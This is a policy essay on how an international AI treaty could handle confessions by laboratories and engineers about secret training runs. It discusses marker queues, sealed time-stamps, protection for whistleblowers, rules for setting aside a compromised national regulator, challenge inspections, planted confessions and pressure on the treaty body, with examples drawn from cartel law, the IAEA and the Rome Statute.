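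A marker with little evidence behind it can do more damage when it binds more authorities. A laboratory could file a vague confession to hold first place while it decided whether to cooperate, and nobody else could obtain immunity in the meantime. The OECD's 2018 paper describes how a similar problem could arise without bad faith. A firm with evidence about some countries and none about others would hold first place in all of them, and a rival that could prove the rest of the cartel would have little reason to come forward. The secretariat concluded that authorities would need the power to ask for more information and withdraw the marker in any country for which the firm could not supply basic information.

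Experience with cartel enforcement suggests that pointless filings are manageable. Germany grants markers automatically on little information, and it told the OECD that fears of a flood of baseless requests had proved unfounded.

Blocking is a greater risk under an AI agreement, because a government might ask a loyal laboratory to block the queue on purpose. Before entering a marker, the international body could demand at least one fact it could check, such as a job log or the serial numbers of some of the chips. It could also require weekly progress reports. A marker for second place might be the most useful safeguard. Nine of the 30 OECD marker systems that the secretariat examined in 2014 offered them. South could then move up automatically if North's marker lapsed, so a blocking filing would delay South's immunity rather than prevent it.

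The EU refuses second-place markers to keep later applicants racing to provide evidence. When a breach has only two or three participants, that race matters less than protection against blocking.

Laboratories that worked together repeatedly might also take turns to confess. To prevent this in cartel cases, South Korea barred companies from receiving immunity twice within five years, and Greece excluded all repeat offenders until 2011. The drawback, according to the OECD's 2018 paper, is that if every member of a new cartel has already used up its immunity, none of them gains from reporting it. Few companies can train the largest AI models, so the same companies would probably be involved repeatedly, and a strict limit could discourage reporting of the breaches that most need it. The body could instead refuse immunity where it found that the participants had planned the confession together.

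Under a single queue or an earliest-date rule, a laboratory could also choose to file with the least demanding regulator. Marker systems differ in their deadlines and in what they require at the start. Of the 30 systems in the OECD's 2014 survey, nine were flexible about what an applicant had to provide, while 21 prescribed a list. If one AI regulator accepted a single vague sentence and gave three months to complete it, every careful lawyer would file there, and its standards would become the global standards. A common list of required facts and a common deadline would remove most of the incentive to do this. The international body could check each filing within two days and let the applicant correct an honest omission without losing its date.

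Every authority that handles a confession can leak it. If, for illustration, each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, a confession would leak in about 23% of cases with five authorities and about 10% with two. A single queue can limit the confession to two authorities, the filing point and the international body, until someone has to act on the information. Separate queues, with or without summary applications, require the confessor to tell every authority whose penalty it fears.

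### Sealed time-stamps

A laboratory can prove when it wrote a confession without revealing its contents. It runs the document through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, always 64 in one widely used function. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can practically recover the text from the string.

North would write its confession, add a long random number, compute the hash and send only the hash to a register, which would record the time. When North later handed over the document and the number, anyone could recompute the hash and check that it matched the one in the register. Confessions on a standard form would be easy to guess, so without the random number a suspicious ministry could fill in the form with North's name and a likely date, compute the hash and look for it in the register.

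Haber and Stornetta described this kind of service in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). They also showed how to link each stamp to earlier ones, so that the operator of the register could not insert a false date later without breaking the chain. *Information Escrows* (2012), by Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, describes a related idea, an intermediary that holds sensitive information and passes it on only under conditions set in advance. For example, the intermediary could hold a harassment complaint and forward it only if another person complained about the same individual. Neither work deals with AI agreements, and the suggestion to apply their ideas to confessions about training runs is new and untested.

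The most promising use of the international register would be to keep regulators honest about filing times. In a single queue, each filing point's computer could hash every confession on arrival and send the result to the register at once. If South's regulator later claimed that South had filed at 09:00, others could check the register for a matching hash from that time. The regulator could prove the date without disclosing the confession. To avoid revealing that someone had confessed, every regulator could send a hash each hour, using random data when it had nothing to report.

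Such a record would not show that a regulator had refused to stamp a filing. The laboratory would have to notice the missing receipt and report it to the international body.

Letting laboratories seal their own confessions is riskier. A hash proves that a document existed by a certain time, but not that it is true. North could seal ten versions, each blaming a different partner, and open the one that suited it. Applicants also could not learn from the register whether first place was free, because comparing two hashes does not show whether the documents concern the same run.

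The worst problem is that a laboratory could use a sealed confession as insurance against being caught. If seals never expired, North and South could each seal a confession on the day they started the run and open it only when inspectors arrived, so neither would have any reason to confess sooner. An expiry period of three days would not solve this, because North could seal a fresh copy every morning. If South then came forward voluntarily and inspectors visited North the next day, North could open a copy older than South's filing and take first place from South.

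Laboratories should therefore be able to seal a confession only in narrow circumstances. The body could know which laboratory was sealing, allow each one perhaps one seal a year, and require it to open the document within 72 hours or lose the date. A seal would still give North a weekend to brief its directors or get its engineers out of the country. It would not stop the run in the meantime, so the body might reasonably refuse seals for breaches that posed an immediate danger.

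Ayres and Unkovic's matching condition suits whistleblowers better than confessors. An engineer who fears being the only one to complain may feel safer if her report goes forward only with a colleague's. If a laboratory's confession stayed sealed until its partner also confessed, either laboratory could deposit a confession and wait, and the body might never receive a report.

### Laboratories and engineers in separate queues

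In a queue shared by companies and individuals, one engineer's confession could use up the only full immunity. North might then face the whole penalty because a junior employee had reached the regulator an hour before its lawyers. It would be useful for North to fear its staff, but it might respond by telling as few of them as possible about its training runs, or by watching them more closely. It would be worse if North confessed first and took the only place, because an engineer who confessed that afternoon could then go to prison for work her employer had ordered.

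Separate queues would avoid both outcomes, but the treaty would have to connect them. A laboratory's immunity should cover the employees who cooperate with it. According to the OECD's 2018 paper, the US Justice Department may exclude highly culpable current staff when it already knew about the conduct, and it presumes that a company's immunity does not extend to former staff. AI researchers change employers often, so a rule limited to current staff could leave out people who built the hidden run and then moved to a competitor. In 2017, Canada was considering immunity for current and former employees even if their company had confessed too late to qualify.

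An engineer's confession should in turn affect her laboratory's immunity. Otherwise, North could ignore the risk that its own staff would report it. The treaty could offer full corporate immunity only until the international body learned of the run from someone else, and a large reduction in penalties after that. North would not know whether an engineer had already confessed, so it would have reason to file quickly. The reduction would have to be large enough that a laboratory would still come forward if it suspected it was too late for full immunity.

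Engineers probably shouldn't be ranked against each other. Two laboratories each have proof of the whole arrangement, but one engineer may know only about the job scheduler and another only about the chip deliveries. A race would give immunity to the first to report and keep the second from coming forward. A common cut-off could create the urgency instead. Any engineer who reported before the body contacted her or her employer would have immunity, and nobody outside the body would know in advance when that contact would come.

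Individuals also have the most to gain from protection that every member must honour. A laboratory can decide that it can afford the combined fines, but an engineer with immunity in four countries loses much of the benefit of confessing if she still faces prison in a fifth, particularly if her family lives there.

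## When the national regulator belongs to the state that ordered the breach

A single queue with national filing points lets a laboratory confess to a regulator it already knows. If the state ordered the breach, confessing to that regulator is dangerous because the confession may reach the officials who gave the order.

### How a confession at home can fail

Suppose again that a ministry secretly ordered North's half of the undeclared training run. North's lawyers file a confession with the national regulator at 09:00. The official who opens it sees the ministry's name and calls a superior, who calls the ministry to ask whether it is true. By noon the ministry knows that North has confessed, which sites the filing describes and probably which engineers supplied the details.

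The ministry can then wipe the logs and move the chips before any inspector arrives. It can arrest the engineers or take away their passports. It can also ask a loyal company that supplied the run to request a marker, and tell the regulator to hold back North's filing until the company is ahead. That company would then have first place in every member state.

How much of this happens depends on the regulator's relationship with its government.

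| Regulator's position | Likely response to the confession | Protection the confessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the government | Registers it and investigates, even if a ministry objects | The ordinary rules of the queue |
| Kept ignorant by the government | Registers it, then alerts the ministry by asking questions | A way to file elsewhere until the evidence is safe |
| Taking part in the breach | Warns the ministry, delays the filing or helps a loyal company | A rule that removes the regulator's queue from the case |

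A confessor usually can't tell whether its national regulator is honest or complicit. Outsiders may need years to establish complicity, as they did with Russian doping. Even an honest regulator can do serious harm with a routine phone call.

### South Korea's report on its own laboratory

In 2004 South Korea reported one of its own laboratories to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In early 2000, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. They produced only about 200 milligrams, but it was enriched to as much as 77%, and South Korea had a duty to declare it.

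To outsiders, the government seemed to be hiding something. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the agency asked to visit the institute's laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. It admitted inspectors in March 2004 but did not let them take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear material. It still maintained that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material.

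The government later said it had not known about the experiments. *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (Kang, Suzuki and Hayes, 2004) gives a similar account, in which the institute hid the work from the science ministry until late June 2004. It confessed then because a new inspection agreement, in force since February, would probably lead to sampling that exposed the work. South Korea told the IAEA on 23 August, and inspectors arrived a week later.

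The August declaration left out some work on converting uranium into metal, which South Korea revealed only after inspectors started checking. In October, after the IAEA asked about information from public sources, the government declared another enrichment experiment, from 1979 to 1981. The reported number of people involved also grew. In September, Kang and colleagues counted four or five researchers in the 2000 experiments, while the IAEA's November report gives about 14 for the laser work.

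The agency's board called the failure to report a matter of "serious concern". But it noted that the quantities were small and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and it welcomed South Korea's cooperation. The published conclusion (IAEA, 2004) contains no penalty. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) called the result effectively a "free pass".

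In effect, South Korea received leniency as a state. An AI treaty could make this explicit by promising milder consequences to a government that forwards a confession about its own laboratory within 24 hours. South Korea took about two months to report, which might be long enough to finish a secret training run and hide the model. The promise should also depend on a full account, since South Korea's was incomplete and inspectors had to find the rest.

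The refused visits also show that bad faith is hard to prove. The officials who turned inspectors away in 2003 may have been concealing the experiments, or they may have believed the institute's denials. A rule for removing a regulator should not depend on knowing whether its officials acted in bad faith.

### A set-aside rule based on the Rome Statute

International criminal law has a test for when a national authority should lose control of a case. The International Criminal Court tries people for crimes such as genocide and war crimes. Under Article 17 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, it must leave a case to a state that is investigating or prosecuting it, unless the state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so.

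The judges can find a state unwilling if its proceedings are meant to shield the suspect, if it has delayed without justification, or if the proceedings are not independent or impartial. Delay or a lack of independence or impartiality counts only if the state's conduct is also inconsistent with an intention to bring the suspect to justice. A state is unable to act if its judicial system has collapsed or is unavailable, so that it cannot obtain the suspect or the evidence, or otherwise carry out proceedings. According to VU Amsterdam, the Court first checks whether the state has investigated the case at all. If it hasn't, the Court has no national proceedings to defer to and need not judge the state's motives.

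Article 17 would need changes for AI because it is aimed at governments that protect the guilty. A government that ordered a secret run might vigorously prosecute the engineer who revealed it, which would look on paper like willingness to enforce the law.

Under a set-aside rule, a national queue would have no effect when the regulator was not independent of the breach. The rule could apply if the government ordered, ran or knowingly protected the breach and had the power to direct the regulator. An independent regulator would keep its queue even if a ministry in its country was guilty. The rule could also apply if the regulator warned a suspect, tampered with a filing or helped punish someone for confessing. If the regulator did nothing for 72 hours after receiving a confession, the international body could take over without having to establish why.

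Judges should make the decision, because government representatives could trade votes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that international search warrants could require approval from a judge whose appointment the host country had accepted. For the set-aside rule, states could accept a standing list of judges when they joined, since a state under suspicion would have a reason to object later. Three judges from the list would hear each case, none of them from the accused state or from a government that had supplied evidence against it.

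The accused state would have no vote and would not see the file until the evidence was safe. The information-sharing rule in the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would therefore need an exception for confessions that implicate the United States or China.

The judges could make a provisional order on reasonable grounds, such as a confessor's detailed account and one important fact from a separate source. The Rome Statute sets a similar standard, a "reasonable basis", for opening an investigation. A final order could require the judges to find it more likely than not that the regulator lacked independence. They would not need to identify the official who ordered the run.

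The Rome Statute's timetable is far too slow to copy. A state has a month to respond to the prosecutor's notice, and if the prosecutor then defers to its investigation, the prosecutor can normally review that choice only after six months or a significant change in circumstances. A state's challenge to the Court's right to hear a case also suspends the prosecutor's investigation until the judges rule, although they can authorise urgent steps to preserve evidence. For AI, the judges could issue a provisional order within 24 hours that stays in force until they hear the accused state, within ten days. The Statute's provision allowing the prosecutor to notify states confidentially, and to limit the information to protect people or prevent the destruction of evidence, is worth keeping.

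The order would also have to deal with markers that the regulator had already issued. An honest laboratory that filed at home should keep its original date, which the international body would copy into its own register. A marker held by a company loyal to the government is harder to deal with, because the company may have real evidence. The body could suspend the marker and give the company seven days to disclose everything it knew, including the government's role. If the company did so, it would keep the place its true filing time had earned. Otherwise the marker would lapse and the next applicant would move up. Any immunity the regulator had granted for the run would bind other members only after the body had confirmed it. The order would not affect markers for unrelated breaches.

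### Filing directly with the international body

Automatic direct filing would avoid most of these decisions. Any confessor could file with the international body alone, and the body would withhold the filing from the confessor's home regulator for a fixed period, perhaps ten days. The confessor would not have to accuse the regulator, and the body would not have to make a finding against a member state. The procedure would protect the confessor whether the regulator was complicit in the breach or unaware of it.

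Direct filing is also more predictable, because an engineer knows who will read her statement. Under the set-aside rule, she must guess before she confesses whether judges will find her regulator compromised.

The drawback is that an honest regulator would learn about a breach on its own territory ten days late, when it might have been able to stop the run on the first afternoon. The body could tell it sooner if the run posed an immediate danger, preferably after moving the confessor to safety. It could also ask the judges for more time if early notice would put someone at risk.

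Direct filing should be the normal route for anyone who suspects the government. The set-aside rule would still be needed for people who had already confessed to their national regulator, and for cases where a compromised regulator had given a loyal company a marker or immunity.

### Prosecution under secrecy law

Neither rule can stop an engineer's own government from prosecuting her. A marker from the international body can protect her from penalties for taking part in the run, at least in states that honour it. But if the run was a state secret, revealing it may be a separate crime, and only her own government can decide whether to prosecute that.

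A treaty could go further than the MIRI draft's ban on retaliation by requiring each state to exempt disclosures to the international body from its secrecy laws. The exemption might work in a country whose courts regularly rule against the government. Elsewhere, a government willing to break the treaty by ordering the run would probably ignore the exemption too.

Scher proposes that national leaders publicly declare secret AI development a serious offence even when a superior orders it. His precedent is a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. The engineer could cite such a declaration in her defence, though it would not bind a prosecutor.

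A treaty can offer her other kinds of protection, most of which work only if she leaves the country. The most important are the asylum, travel documents and safe transit in the MIRI draft. For people who report AI violations from abroad, Beri and Baker also recommend witness protection and S visas, which the United States gives to foreign informants. But asylum alone would not stop the host country from prosecuting her for her part in the run. She would also need immunity there, and a promise from every other member not to extradite her on secrecy charges.

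An engineer who has just fled would also need money. Scher points to the American financial regulator's reward programme, which has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests paying only when investigators can independently confirm an allegation, so that employees have less reason to invent one. But the engineer can't wait months for that confirmation. The international body could pay her living costs from the start and hold back any large reward until inspectors had checked her account.

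A confessor's relatives may be the greatest difficulty. The asylum offer would cover them, but a government can watch the confessor's parents or stop them at the airport. The United Nations considered this problem before the 2003 Iraq war, when inspectors planned to interview Iraqi weapons scientists abroad, with their families beyond Saddam Hussein's reach. Time's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* reported that the inspectors could not take anyone who declined to go. An AI body would have the same limit, and an engineer with a sick parent might reasonably stay silent.

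### Making contact under surveillance

None of this helps unless the engineer can reach the international body without her government noticing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that standard tools for secure internet communication, such as the Tor anonymity network, were not designed for people whom the state may be filming or whose computers it may have compromised. Meeting in person, in a building the inspectors control, is safer.

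A right to private meetings is not enough. In early 2003 the UN inspectors in Iraq had the authority to interview anyone alone. They requested private interviews with 13 Iraqis, but at first none took place. The latest two people they had approached insisted on a witness, according to UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*. Iraq had reportedly discouraged scientists from speaking privately, and relented only in mid-February, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. Some private interviews followed, but anyone who accepted one visibly chose to be alone with the inspectors.

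*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes routine visits, which would avoid that choice. The treaty would require laboratories to send relevant employees to the inspectors' office at regular intervals, for visits of equal length whether or not they had anything to report. A laboratory might leave out people who knew too much or send impostors, so inspectors could compare the names with publications and social media, and test whether visitors had the knowledge their jobs required.

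Routine visits could also prompt people to report sooner. At least 67% of the whistleblowers studied by Beri and Baker first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Reporting within a year is fairly quick for a fraud that lasts several years, but a secret training run could be over in months.

### From an engineer's first contact to an inspection

Suppose an engineer at North scheduled the jobs for the secret run. Every three months, North must send 240 technical staff to the international body's local office, one at a time, for 20-minute visits.

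On day 1 she attends her normal appointment. She reads North's declaration for her data centre on a screen that neither North's representative nor the inspector can see. The declaration lists 4,000 chips as idle on October nights when she knows they were training a model. In the private part of the visit, she tells the inspector that the declaration is false, that the ministry ordered the run and that she took part. She brings no files, because copying them might set off an alarm. She gives the dates of the run, the building that houses the chips and the company that delivered them, all of which the body can check.

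The inspector records the engineer's marker under a code number, and the engineer leaves after 20 minutes like everyone else. If engineers have a common cut-off instead of a race to confess first, the marker proves that she confessed before the body contacted her or North about the breach. The treaty would have to specify that a routine visit does not count as such contact, because otherwise nobody could qualify during one.

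Over the next week, the body compares her account with electricity records and chip deliveries. The building drew nearly full power on the nights when its chips were supposedly idle. The body does not notify the national regulator. On day 9 she flies abroad with her husband and son, apparently on holiday, and a member state admits them under the asylum rule. Her mother decides to stay behind.

On day 10 the body seeks approval for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Existing and proposed treaties differ on how to approve one. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it. The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), which has not entered into force, requires votes in favour, as does the version of the MIRI draft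 on the If Anyone Builds It website.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty | MIRI draft (website) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Three-quarters of the council needed to block | At least 30 votes needed to approve | Majority needed to approve |
| Time limit for the vote | 12 hours | 96 hours | None in the inspection article |
| Can the accused state vote? | No | No | No exclusion in the inspection article |
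| Who can start the process? | A member state | A member state | A member state or the body's own analysts |
| Can it rest on a confession alone? | Apparently, if a state adopts it | No, it needs monitoring or technical data | Yes, if the information is credible |

An AI treaty should combine the chemical weapons vote with the MIRI draft's starting point. The engineer would then not need a government to sponsor her confession, and the accused state's allies would have to assemble a large majority within hours to stop an inspection. The MIRI paper's initial council has only two members, the United States and China. A simple majority would require both votes, so each could veto an inspection of itself. If the accused state could not vote, its rival would decide alone, which neither government would be likely to accept. A council that small should leave the decision to the judges.

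Suppose the inspection is approved. The website draft gives the state 24 hours to open the site. Until then, officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. This could catch a lorry full of chips but would not stop an operator inside from deleting logs, so inspectors should look first for evidence that is hard to remove in a day, such as the chips themselves, their serial numbers and the power equipment. On day 11 they find 4,000 chips in the building she described, and several still hold data from the run. Her immunity becomes final in the member states, though she still can't go home.

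The procedure might fail at several points. According to Scher, no state has ever used the Chemical Weapons Convention's right to a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether a government with something to hide would let inspectors in on time. The 240 visits also conceal her identity less well than they seem to. If only 12 people knew about the run, the ministry would have just 12 suspects, and the most obvious would be the one who had just left the country.

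OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Future projects will likely need fewer people, because AI systems now do a growing share of research and a ministry could choose a few loyal engineers to supervise them. The international body should therefore also invite reports from people who build and maintain data centres, deliver chips or handle the payments. They may not know what the model is for, but they can report a building that does not appear in any declaration.

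### States that refuse to join

Governments might reject a treaty that lets their citizens report secret programmes to foreigners. Even an honest government would object if it had military data centres to protect. Limits on what an employee may disclose would help address this objection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the two sides agree in advance on the questions inspectors may ask, and that whistleblowers not transfer models, data or code outside a secure system.

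Nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though it gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection. That offers some encouragement, but states may have found this power easier to accept because no one has used it. They would probably accept direct filing more readily than the set-aside rule, because direct filing treats every regulator alike. If negotiators could get only one of the two, they should choose direct filing.

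### Planted confessions

A rival intelligence service could recruit an employee to make a false confession and use the resulting inspection to look inside a military site. A government could also plant false confessions about itself to discredit the system or use up the country's inspections, which the website draft limits to 20 a year.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the IAEA guards against false information by comparing states' declarations, inspectors' findings and other sources. The value of such checks depends on how easily a false confession could pass them. Suppose half of all confessions accusing a government are planted. If 90% of true confessions and 20% of planted ones would pass a check, a confession that passes is about 82% likely to be true. One that also passes a second, independent check of the same quality is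 about 95% likely to be true.

A competent intelligence service could plant a more convincing confession by describing a real secret building, with the correct address and power use, and lying only about what happened inside. If 80% of planted confessions passed the first check, a pass would raise the chance that a confession was true to only 53%. The international body should therefore look for evidence of the training run itself, such as the pattern of power use over time or an account from a second employee, before it sends inspectors to a military site.

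The test-ban treaty allows its council to punish a state for a frivolous or abusive request by charging it for the preparations or suspending its right to request inspections or serve on the council. Similar penalties would deter governments from making abusive requests openly. They would be harder to apply when a government plants a confessor, because the body would have to prove who sent her. Inspectors could limit the damage by reporting only facts relevant to the treaty, as the website draft requires.

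### Capture of the international body

A government could also influence the body that receives the confession. Global Issues reported that South Korean officials pressed the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, not to disclose the uranium enrichment even to the agency's board. His November 2004 report described the experiments in detail, so the pressure evidently failed. But South Korea was cooperating with the inspectors by then, and the agency did not depend on it the way an AI body might depend on the United States or China.

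Powerful members can also push an international body to act too aggressively. Some American officials wanted UN inspectors to remove Iraqi scientists by force. *Spiriting away scientists*, in The Scientist, quotes Blix's reply that his team was "in nobody's pocket".

An AI treaty should not rely on the body having a chief like Blix. The treaty could require the body, when it receives a confession, to deposit a sealed copy with the registry of the judges who decide set-aside cases. If the body neither acted within 14 days nor gave the judges a good reason for waiting, the registry would open the copy and the judges could order an inspection themselves. The confession could then leak from one more place, but fewer people would see it than if the confessor sent it to several governments.

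The sealed copy would protect against an official who suppressed a confession. It would help much less if the accused government supplied most of the international body's money, staff and intelligence, because the judges could order an inspection but would still need that government to open the site.
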